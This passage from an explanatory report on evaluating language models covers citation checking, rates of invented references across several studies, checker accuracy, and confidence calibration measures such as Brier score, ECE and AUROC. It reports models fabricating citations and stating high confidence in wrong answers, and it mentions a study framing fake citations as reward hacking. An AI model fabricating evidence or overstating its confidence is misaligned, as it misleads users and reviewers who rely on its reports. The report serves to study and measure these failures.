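0.471 = 0.761x + 0.091(1 − x)

This gives x = 0.567, the corrected rate of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. The classifier would have returned 47.1% on every run, almost ten points too low by this estimate. The correction depends on a small sample. If the classifier had accepted five of the 33 unsupported statements instead of three, the corrected rate would be 52.4%.

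The 56.7% also excludes factual statements with no citation, which made up another 20.8% of all statements. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues do when calculating recall, would lower the figure to about 40%. Both figures leave out statements for which a cited page was unavailable and the remaining pages gave no support.

Agnoli and colleagues also used a model judge to grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians. An Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. A cited page can support a false statement or fail to mention a true one.

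## Citations of evidence that does not exist

An evaluator can judge whether a source supports a statement only if the source exists. In the refund replies, E9 and E11 refer to evidence that does not exist. When the evidence is a short numbered list, a program can find such citations by looking them up in the list. When a model may cite any publication, the program has to search for each one, and a search can miss a publication that exists.

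### One count, three rates

In a closed packet, the program tests whether cited evidence exists by checking each cited identifier against the list of items that the model received. The ten refund replies contain 14 citations, and two of those citations fail the test. Eight of the replies cite something, and two of those eight contain one failed citation each.

| What the rate describes | Calculation | Result |
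|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to nothing (the nonexistent-citation rate) | 2/14 | 14.3% |
| Replies with citations that include a nonexistent one | 2/8 | 25.0% |
| All cases that include a nonexistent one | 2/10 | 20.0% |

The rate per citation falls when replies cite more real items, even irrelevant ones. If each of the eight replies had cited one more, the rate would have fallen to 2/22, or 9.1%, while the share of affected cases would have stayed at 20%. The rate per case is therefore more useful to a shop that wants to know how often a decision needs a second look. The rate per case counts case 8 as unaffected, although nobody knows what its unreadable reply cited.

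Citation precision, measured against the reference set, already counts nonexistent items as wrong. It splits into two parts:

citation precision = (1 − nonexistent-citation rate) × precision among existing citations

8/14 = 12/14 × 8/12

Six of the 14 citations are wrong, so precision is 57.1%. Two of the six, E9 and E11, refer to evidence that does not exist. The other four are real items that don't belong: E1 in case 3, E7 in case 4, E2 in case 6 and E5 in case 10. Precision equals the share of citations that exist (85.7%) multiplied by the share of those that are correct (66.7%). Deleting E9 and E11 before scoring would therefore raise precision to 66.7%, although the model would have chosen its evidence no better.

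If the program first changed every identifier above E8 to E8, much as the scorer for the psychosis interviews did with invalid turn numbers, the nonexistent-citation rate would drop to zero. Precision would stay at 57.1%, because E8 is wrong in both affected cases.

### Few invented identifiers, many wrong ones

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, ran this membership test on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimiser chose one to three cards for a household's spending and produced a numbered list of evidence, typically 14 to 22 items. A language model then explained the choice as a series of claims. Each claim had fields for its type, the evidence it cited, and the names and numbers it used. A program checked four things:

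1. Every cited identifier exists in the evidence.
2. Every declared name is on the list of permitted names.
3. Every declared number matches a permitted number exactly.
4. The cited evidence is of the type that this kind of claim requires.

If a claim failed, the program sent the model the reason and a request for a corrected list. Each model wrote 150 explanations, and its prompt included the full evidence and a list of the valid identifiers.

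| Errors in 150 explanations | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent identifiers, first attempt | 6 | 1 |
| Nonexistent identifiers, after one repair | 4 | 0 |
| Claims citing the wrong type of evidence, after one repair | 652 | 841 |

The number of errors fell by a third, from six to four, but the number of claims also fell. Gupta's other results imply that GPT-4o mini made about 1,220 claims at first and 930 after the repair, so the error rate only fell from 0.49% to 0.43%. With so few errors, that small change could be chance.

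After the repair, all the evidence Sonnet cited existed, but about 46% of its claims cited the wrong type. For example, a claim that a card's annual fee is worth paying must cite the item that calculates when the fee pays for itself. In a smaller rerun across three models, 25 of the 40 rejected claims of this kind instead cited an item naming the best card for a spending category.

The original prompt did not include the rule for which type of evidence each claim needed, so some of these failures occurred because the models had not been given the rule. But the repair message included it, and Sonnet's failures fell only from 985 to 841. Gupta also asked three people to review 25 of these rejections without seeing the program's verdict, and a majority agreed with the program on 22.

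The membership test checks only what the model enters in its citation fields. One claim included the phrase "general purchases", which is not a permitted name, but passed because its citation fields were empty. A model that cites nothing has a nonexistent-citation rate of zero, so the rate should appear beside the number of citations or a measure of recall.

Gupta's system also removes every failed claim before a user sees the explanation, so no displayed citation can point to missing evidence, whichever model wrote it. A comparison of models therefore has to use the unfiltered replies.

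### Identifiers that fail or pass by accident

A model may write "E04", "e4" or "item E4" for E4. A strict comparison counts each of these as nonexistent. If the model had written "E04" in case 1, the nonexistent-citation rate for the refund replies would rise from 14.3% to 21.4%, and precision would fall from 57.1% to 50.0%. The evaluator can prevent this by setting a rule in advance that ignores capitals, spaces and leading zeros. The rule should not turn "E14" into "E4", because that would be guessing at the intended citation.

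Gupta's number check can mistake a formatting difference for an invented number. It recorded 388 number errors in GPT-4o mini's 150 first attempts, but these include differences such as 2400.0 for 2400.00. In four of 25 sampled claims, the check rejected numbers that all three human reviewers accepted, mainly because of such formatting differences. It is unknown how many of the 388 were real errors.

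The opposite mistake is to accept an item that exists but that the model never saw. Suppose the shop numbers all its documents from R1 to R50000 and puts eight of them in a packet. A model that makes up "R20417" has named a real document, probably another customer's. A lookup in the shop's whole archive would accept that number or any other in the range, so the program needs to check the packet instead.

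This matters more when a model searches for its own evidence, because no fixed packet exists. *APTINVESTBENCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that investigate simulated intrusions into computer networks. It keeps separate lists of the records that were available, those the agent's searches returned, and those its report cited. A valid report can cite only records that the searches returned. The agent may still not have read them, since a search may return just an identifier and a preview of the record.

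### Invented quotations

A model can cite a real item but attribute words to it that it does not contain. A text search can detect this error. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a procedure called a Tribunal. Two model calls propose findings for or against a claim, each with a quotation, and code compares every quotation with the cited passage. Another model then judges what the quotation establishes without seeing the first model's interpretation. Code derives the verdict from the remaining findings, or abstains if none remain.

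They ran the Tribunal on 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. When it reached a verdict, it was correct 77% to 81% of the time, depending on the models used. Around a fifth of its verdicts were wrong, even though every finding behind them had passed both the quotation check and the second model's review.

In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Single models and the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. A few of those passages may have been relevant by chance. In all other cases, the Tribunal based its verdicts on genuine quotations unrelated to the claim.

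Cutting a quotation short can reverse its meaning. If the shop's policy includes the sentence "We do not refund opened items", a search for "refund opened items" finds an exact match. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this error but would also reject some harmless excerpts.

### When the schema allows only valid identifiers

Constrained decoding can limit the model to identifiers in the packet, which makes the nonexistent-citation rate zero for every model.

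In refund case 5, the model would have to replace E9 with another item or end the list. If it picked at random from the seven items it had not already cited, it would have a one in seven chance of picking E5, the only one that belongs. In case 6, no item is right, so whatever replaced E11 would also be wrong. The nonexistent-citation rate would fall from 14.3% to zero, but expected precision would rise only from 57.1% to (8 + 1/7) ÷ 14 = 58.2%.

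Restricting a model to valid identifiers makes sense in a deployed system, where an invalid one could break the next step, but measuring how often the model invents evidence requires a run without that restriction.

### References to published work

Gupta illustrates the harm from invented references with a February 2025 case in which a US court sanctioned three lawyers for a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The lawyers had no packet listing the cases they could cite. Without such a list, someone has to search for a case or paper and find nothing to establish that it does not exist.

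*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 models invent academic references. The models date from December 2024 to September 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. Each prompt named one of 40 fields of computer science and a representative paper, then asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references in JSON and prohibited an empty list. Each model had to produce 28,800 references in total.

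A program then looked up each reference:

1. It searched its stored results from earlier lookups.
2. It searched DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and Google Scholar.
3. If these failed, it searched the web.
4. If that failed too, a language model extracted the title again, in case the program had misread the reference, and the searches were repeated.
5. It compared the cited title with the closest title found, and accepted the reference if their similarity was above 0.9.

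A long title can differ by about one or two words and still meet the threshold. The decision does not depend on authors, year or journal, so a citation with a real title and invented authors passes.

The share of references that failed ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Hunyuan A13B. These rates exclude replies the program could not parse. The last column below shows accepted references as a share of all 28,800 requested.

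| Model | References checked | Failed the check | Accepted, as a share of those requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27,973 | 14.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28,800 | 21.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 28,366 | 50.9% | 48.3% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 11,090 | 78.6% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28,627 | 80.0% | 19.9% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 16,094 | 94.9% | 2.8% |

UI-TARS had a slightly lower failure rate than Grok 4 Fast, but fewer than half of UI-TARS's replies were readable, and it gave less than half as many acceptable references.

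These rates are high partly because of the prompt. A model that could recall only six suitable papers still had to list more, and the prompt required "realistic and credible references" without offering a way to decline. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens when someone writes a paper. In Gupta's test, by contrast, the prompt included the valid identifiers, and nonexistent ones were rare.

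The rate also depends on the subject and date of the references. Averaged over the models, it was 28.8% for language processing research and 80.2% for digital libraries. Among references dated 2000, 27.6% failed, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The models' training data included few papers from 2025, if any. An evaluator could change the average substantially by choosing different fields or asking for newer work.

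Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help, and GPT-5's failure rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. However, Xu and colleagues turned these features on through an intermediary service and warn that this may not have activated the providers' full search tools, so the result is little evidence of how a model with working search would perform.

Systems with search usually cite web addresses, which a program can test by opening them. The links that failed in the PwC study may include addresses that the models invented and addresses of real pages that had moved, been removed or blocked the program. A copy in a web archive would show that a page once existed, but the lack of a copy would not show that a model invented the address.

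### Why "not found" does not mean "fabricated"

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, allow for failed searches by using three labels. They asked four models without search to write paragraphs on 144 questions and collected 17,443 references. A program looked up each one in two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match from 0 to 1:

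score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × journal or venue

A reference is labelled "existing" if its score is at least 0.85, "unresolved" if the score is from 0.60 up to 0.85, and "fabricated" if the score is lower or there is no match. If a model gives a real paper's exact title and year but invents the authors and journal, the reference scores 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 and is labelled "unresolved", whereas Xu and colleagues' program would accept it. A real book that neither database lists would be labelled "fabricated", so this label still includes some real references that the search missed.

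The researchers checked 100 references by hand:

| Program's label | Exists | Still unresolved | Fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 | 35 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 | 33 |

Nearly half of the unresolved references were fabricated, about one in nine existed, and people could not determine whether the rest existed. It would therefore be wrong to treat the whole group as real or as fabricated.

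How unresolved references are counted has a large effect on the result. With the basic prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed, 46.2% were unresolved and 15.7% were fabricated. The nonexistent-citation rate is 15.7% if all unresolved references count as real, and 61.9% if they all count as fabricated. Dividing the unresolved references in the proportions from the manual check gives 15.7 + 46.2 × 16/35 = 36.8% fabricated and leaves 19.8% unresolved. This estimate assumes that the 35 checked references, which came from all four models, are typical of Claude's.

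Zhao and colleagues also asked for references from a limited range of years, always ending in 2025. Under this limit, the share of Claude's references that existed fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's share fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. The models nearly always put a permitted year on the reference, so a program that checked only the format and the dates would have found almost nothing wrong.

### From 17.0% to 0.14%

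İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited the references in 50 published survey papers about language models. The paper's first version reported that 939 of the references (17.0%) could not be found and interpreted this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter then audited the same papers again, found that none of the 939 was fabricated, and withdrew the conclusion.

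Much of the problem came from how the first program read the papers. It extracted text from PDF files and searched for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles. Its search pattern also captured some of the text after the DOI, so a reference with a valid DOI could fail because the program had looked up a longer string that no publisher had registered. The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

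For the second audit, İlter took the references from the papers' typesetting files instead of extracting them from PDFs. The new procedure searched four sources and never counted a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. References without a full match went through another search and then a manual review. Of 9,281 references, 9,012 could be checked, and 13 were fabricated (0.14%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.25%). The first audit's figure was about 120 times as high.

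The original program was wrong about every reference it called a phantom, and it also missed all 13 fabricated references. Nine of these were in papers from which it had extracted nothing, and it did not flag the other four.

Nine of the 13 citations described the subject of a real work but gave it invented authors and a changed title or venue. Two of these included the real work's correct identifier on the preprint server arXiv, so checking the identifier alone would not catch them. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. A program therefore needs to check that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same work, and a person still needs to review the doubtful cases.

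Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers. The interval of 0.08% to 0.25% treats the references as independent, so it is too narrow as a guide to other surveys. A different set of 50 papers might include none like those two, or several. Fabricated references made up 0.14% of all references but appeared in three or four of the 50 papers, or 6% to 8%.

### Testing the checker

In each of these studies, researchers checked some of their program's results by hand. The table shows how often a flagged reference was invalid or fabricated.

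| Program | References from | Flags checked | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | language models | 400 | 392 (98%) |
| Xu and colleagues | published papers | 2,530 | 739 (29%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | language models | 33 | 29 (88%) |
| İlter, first version | published papers | 939 | 0 (0%) |

Xu and colleagues used the same program and threshold in both of their rows. In the second, they ran the program on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from computer science conferences. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing the references it flagged. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 136 described real works with wrong details, and nobody could trace the other 603.

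The program did so much worse on published papers mainly because invalid references are rare there. Suppose a checker catches every fabricated reference and wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000. If half of 100,000 references are fabricated, it makes 50,000 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. If only 30 are fabricated, the same checker makes 30 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are right. Extracting text from PDF files probably caused further errors on the published papers.

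Fabricated references are so rare that a checker can be highly accurate without finding any. A program that called all of İlter's 9,012 references real would be right 99.86% of the time. Fabrication is even rarer in medicine. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that researchers at Columbia University found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references, or one in 24,000. The same program would be 99.996% accurate on those references. An evaluation of a checker should therefore report the share of fabricated references it catches and the share of its flags that are correct.

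The share of fabricated references that a program catches is hard to measure when fabrications are rare. Xu and colleagues reviewed 400 of the references that their program had accepted in published papers and found no invalid ones. But if 0.75% of the accepted references were invalid, a random sample of 400 would still contain none about 5% of the time. In a collection of 2.2 million, 0.75% is more than 16,000 references, far more than the 739 they found, so the sample cannot show that the program caught most of the invalid references.

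Some citation errors have ordinary human causes. Sixteen papers cited AugMix, a well-known work, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on a conference website supplied that title. The work exists, and the error can be explained without a model having invented anything.

Language models did badly when asked whether references were real. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 100 references from their audit, half of them valid. Average accuracy was 38%, while guessing would have scored about 50%. The best model, ERNIE 4.5, reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references along with 44 of the 50 valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%. Since the average was well below chance, something in these references probably misled the models, perhaps that some of the invalid ones were familiar papers with a wrong title.

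### Questions with no right citation

Another approach is to ask for evidence that the evaluator knows does not exist. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) wrote 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, 300 of which have no correct citation. Naboulsi searched four databases for titles similar to each candidate question's invented subject and rejected the question if there was even a partial match. A second program rejected candidates that were too close in meaning to a real work. In a trial, it caught all 30 near-duplicates but also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were related but different. Rejecting too many candidates is safer than rejecting too few, because a correct citation would look fabricated if one of these questions did have an answer.

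Any citation a model gives for these 300 questions counts as fabricated. This rule removes most of the uncertainty about failed searches, but it does not distinguish inventing a paper from citing a real one that does not answer the question. Both errors occur in refund case 6, where E2 and E11 are equally wrong but only E11 does not exist.

Naboulsi used the questions to study whether asking models for citations makes them invent some. The study compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in the instruction-trained versions but not in most base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Requiring an "evidence" field is the same kind of request, so a model may cite more nonexistent items than it would if the field were optional.

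Longer answers have more room for invented references, so Naboulsi also compared asking for citations with asking for an answer of similar length. The difference was 12.6 points with the scoring procedure registered before the study, and more than twice that, 28.4 points, with a corrected procedure.

The checker in this study was a language model that searched the web. Its searches became less reliable while Naboulsi was collecting data, and it increasingly failed to confirm real works. Naboulsi therefore treats the rates from that period as upper limits. A checker that depends on live search can change like this even when its prompt and model stay the same, so the evaluator should save the search results with each verdict. Rechecking a fixed set of known references at intervals would show when the change began.

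### Real evidence that does not establish the claim

An intrusion report can cite only real records and still leave most of the attack without enough support, as in the reports that Wang and colleagues tested.

The agents investigated attacks hidden among millions of log entries. With complete logs, 70.1% of the attacker's actions that the records could establish needed at least two records. For example, one record may show that a numbered process created a suspicious file, and another may show which program had that number, so naming the program that created the file requires both. As in FEVER, a report earns credit for an action only if it cites every record in at least one combination that establishes the action.

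The rule against citing unseen records kept nonexistent citations out of every valid report, but most actions still lacked enough cited evidence. Across 11 models, the agents cited sufficient evidence for an average of only 25.0% of the actions that the available records could establish. For another 19.3%, their searches returned sufficient evidence, but the agents left at least one necessary record out of their citations. For the remaining 55.7%, the searches did not return sufficient evidence.

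## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An evaluator can judge the last field of the refund replies, "confidence", only across many decisions. If the stated numbers are probabilities, about 95% of the decisions with a confidence of 0.95 should be correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of decisions that are correct at that confidence. An evaluator may also want to know whether correct decisions have higher stated confidence than wrong ones, which is a separate property.

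Nazzal measured both stated confidence and accuracy in the medical reasoning study introduced earlier. The small model gpt-4.1-nano read invented patient histories and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems related to depression. The prompt defined confidence as the probability that the chosen diagnosis was correct, given only the history. In 27 of the 135 trials, the history was deliberately too ambiguous to have a correct diagnosis, so the figures below cover the other 108.

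| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% |
| Mean confidence | 78.4% |
| Brier score | 0.077 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.151 |
| AUROC | 0.876 |

The paper also gives an accuracy of 94.4% and an AUROC of 0.873 in places, but its detailed results add up to seven errors in 108 trials, which is an accuracy of 93.5%.

### Four measures of the same numbers

Each measure uses a decision's stated confidence p, from 0 to 1, and its result y, which is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The refund examples use the nine parsed replies, because case 8 has no readable confidence.

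The simplest measure is the confidence gap:

confidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy

gpt-4.1-nano was underconfident: its mean stated confidence minus its accuracy was 78.4 − 93.5 = −15.1 percentage points. The refund model was overconfident, with a gap of 76.7 − 66.7 = +10 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that states 0.9 confidence on ten wrong decisions and 0.1 on ten correct ones has a gap of zero.

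The Brier score prevents this by squaring each error before averaging:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and always stating a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.25. In refund case 1, a correct decision with a confidence of 0.95 adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 to the total. In case 3, a wrong decision with a confidence of 0.90 adds 0.90² = 0.81. The nine values add up to 1.925, and dividing by nine gives a Brier score of 0.214. Case 3 accounts for 42% of it.

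Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups decisions into bins by their stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of decisions in the bin × |mean confidence − accuracy|)

With the refund replies split at 0.75, the two bins are:

| Stated confidence | Replies | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
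| Below 0.75 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 5/9 × 0.10 + 4/9 × 0.10 = 0.10. For gpt-4.1-nano, the ECE of 0.151 is the same size as the confidence gap, so the model was not overconfident in any bin. An overconfident bin would have made the ECE larger than the gap.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence values give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

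Pairing each of the six correct refund decisions with each of the three wrong ones gives 18 pairs. Cases 1 and 5, both at 0.95, have higher confidence than all three wrong decisions. Case 2, at 0.90, has higher confidence than two and ties with case 3, which counts as half. Cases 4 and 7 each have higher confidence than two, and case 9, at 0.50, is higher than none. The total is 3 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 12.5, so AUROC is 12.5/18 = 0.694. The AUROC of 0.876 for gpt-4.1-nano comes from 101 × 7 = 707 pairs.

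### Calibrated but uninformative

A model that always states its average accuracy is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which decisions are wrong. The table compares the refund replies with two altered versions.

| Confidence stated | Gap | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | +0.10 | 0.214 | 0.10 | 0.694 |
| 0.667 on every reply | 0 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.500 |
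| Original values minus 0.10 | 0 | 0.204 | 0 | 0.694 |

Stating a confidence of 0.667 every time removes the calibration error, but the confidence then gives no information about individual decisions. Subtracting 0.10 from every stated confidence also removes the calibration error, at least if the boundary between the bins moves down by 0.10 too. This leaves AUROC unchanged because the replies stay in the same order.

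Stating the same confidence on every trial would also have improved two of the medical results. If gpt-4.1-nano had always stated 93.5%, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.061 instead of 0.077, but a doctor could not have used its stated confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

Confidence can also be badly calibrated but still useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. Of the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, it solved nine (10.3%), while its mean stated probability was 61.7%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than always stating 0.5, and the ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was still 0.714, so the model usually gave higher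 probabilities to the problems it solved than to those it didn't.

The design partly explains the size of the overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself and could not state a probability below 50%, so the list favoured problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated. The AUROC is based on only nine successes, some of which used similar proofs. The probabilities were also forecasts made before any attempt, whereas the refund model states its confidence in a decision it has already made.

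High accuracy does not guarantee a good AUROC either. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 questions and asked them whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. The two responses together gave four confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 94.3% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.522, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.7% of the time with an AUROC of 0.717. Gemini kept 96.6% of its answers, and its accuracy was the same on those it kept and those it withdrew.

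DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.031. It kept 18.1% of its answers and withdrew the rest, but only 25.3% of the kept answers were right, compared with 98.6% of the withdrawn ones. Reversing its responses would give an AUROC of 0.969, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, but in the wrong direction. A result so far below 0.5 may mean that the model misunderstood the question or that the scorer reversed the labels. An evaluator should read some of the replies before concluding that the model's judgment is backwards.

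### Why honesty gives the best expected Brier score

Suppose a decision has a true probability q of being correct and the model states p. The Brier score for that decision is (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. On average it is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's stated confidence, p, affects only the (p − q)² term of the expected score, which is smallest when p = q. If q is 0.70, stating 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0.95 gives 0.2725. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

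Averaging the absolute difference between stated confidence p and outcome y would reward overstated confidence. If the true probability of a correct answer, q, is 0.70, stating 0.70 gives an expected difference of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30. Squaring the differences is therefore essential to avoid favouring models that overstate their confidence. It does not make a model honest, because the score has no effect on the model unless someone trains it on that score.

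The other part of the formula, q(1 − q), depends on how uncertain the decision is. A model can therefore get a better Brier score by becoming more accurate, without becoming better calibrated. Among the models Nazzal compared, gpt-5.5 got all 108 diagnoses right and had a Brier score of 0.063, all of it due to underconfidence. Its AUROC was undefined because it had no wrong decisions to pair with the right ones.

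ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Guessing among four options and stating 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. They also report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score and that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. That is too close to support the claim, particularly with a measure that also depends on accuracy.

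Their rule for unreadable replies is useful, though. They assign a random answer with 25% confidence instead of omitting the reply, so a model cannot improve its score by refusing hard questions. Refund case 8 has three options, so the equivalent is a random decision with a confidence of 1/3. Its expected contribution is 1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² = 0.222, which makes the Brier score over all ten cases 0.215. Scoring case 8 as a wrong decision with full confidence would make the overall score 0.293.

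### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. For the refund replies, it is 0.10 with one bin or with two bins split at 0.75, but 0.322 with ten bins of equal width. Three of the five occupied bins in the ten-bin version hold a single reply. Accuracy in those bins is either 0% or 100%, so it can't match a stated confidence in between.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.25 on these nine decisions with ten bins, so most of the 0.322 comes from the small sample. An evaluator can run this check on any dataset by repeatedly drawing random results from the stated probabilities and computing the ECE each time.

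AUROC doesn't need bins, but it is also unstable when there are few errors. If the model's stated confidence in refund case 9 had been 0.65 instead of 0.50, AUROC would have risen from 0.694 to 0.806.

ECE depends on the choice of bins even in large samples. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) computed ECE for GPT-5.2's replies to 1,000 academic knowledge questions. It was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held about the same number of replies. ECE values are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins, whereas the Brier score needs no bins.

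### Where the medical model was overconfident

On average, gpt-4.1-nano was underconfident, but it was overconfident in one group of cases. Nazzal combined four levels of clear or moderate evidence with three kinds of information (clear, conflicting and missing), which made 12 conditions of nine trials each. Accuracy exceeded mean confidence in 11 conditions. In the other, the moderate Alzheimer-type decline with conflicting signs described earlier, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 28.3 points.

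ECE does not reveal this group's overconfidence because its bins mix cases from different conditions. The nine trials shared bins with correct diagnoses with similar confidence. When confidence and accuracy are compared within each of the 12 conditions, the average difference is 0.199, while the ECE is 0.151. Raising every confidence by 15 points would correct the overall gap but worsen the overconfidence in this condition.

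The model's stated confidence was about 5 points lower when information was missing, but conflicting evidence had no measurable effect on it. On the 27 ambiguous trials excluded from the calibration figures, mean confidence was 68.3%, compared with the 50% expected when there is no reason to prefer either of two diagnoses. However, the model's output on all 27 trials did include a statement that more information was needed.

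The AUROC of 0.876 partly reflects the mix of easy and hard cases. The model was right on every case with strong evidence and also stated more confidence on those cases, which alone separates many correct decisions from wrong ones. After adjusting for evidence strength, type of information and prompt format, Nazzal found that the model still stated 5.2 points more confidence in correct decisions than in wrong ones. Its confidence was therefore somewhat informative beyond these factors, though much less than 0.876 might suggest.

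These results come from a pilot with one small model and one pair of diagnoses. The 108 trials used 36 histories, each under three prompts, so they are not independent. All seven errors came from at most six histories. Presenting the options by name instead of by letter lowered confidence by 3.2 points, so the wording of the prompt also matters. Nazzal's comparison with other models gave no simple trend:

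| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 93.5% | 0.876 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | undefined |

With four to seven errors for each of the three models in the middle, a few different replies could change their order.

### What a typed confidence number measures

A schema that allows any number from 0 to 1 suggests more precision than models provide. In the tests by Dai and Wang, which used a scale from 0 to 100, each of six models used the same three values in 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68.4% of its replies. It was right in 79% of those and 78% of all its replies, so a stated confidence of 100 barely helped to identify right answers. Newer models also state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident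 Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more on one part of the test. Its mean confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right.

Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale and measured metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 if a model's confidence captures all the information its answers show it has. A scale from 0 to 20 raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. When the lowest permitted value was 60, the models' ratings still clustered near 100, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. With an unusual range of 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies were well outside it.

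Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But if more than two-thirds of its replies tie at 100, and those replies are barely more accurate than the rest, AUROC cannot exceed about 0.6, even if the remaining replies are ranked perfectly. The small gains from the 0–20 scale therefore need checking against the saved replies. The bunching of confidence values is better established because other studies have also found it. Whether or not those gains hold up, an evaluator should give every model the same scale and publish how often each value occurs.

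Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether the number is an estimate of correctness at all. The study tested eight models in two phases:

1. The model answered a question and then stated its confidence. The prompt did not mention that it would later have a chance to withdraw the answer.
2. The model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which would show it to an imaginary user, or to reply "I don't know".

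Kumaran computed one AUROC for how well stated confidence predicted correctness and another for how well it predicted commitment. The AUROC for commitment was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence format. Kumaran also tested token probabilities, which the model assigned to the answer options. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, these predicted commitment and correctness about equally well, with an average difference of 0.015 in AUROC.

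A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some level, confidence will predict commitment almost perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder predicted commitment with a median AUROC of 0.64 but correctness with 0.49, which is no better than chance.

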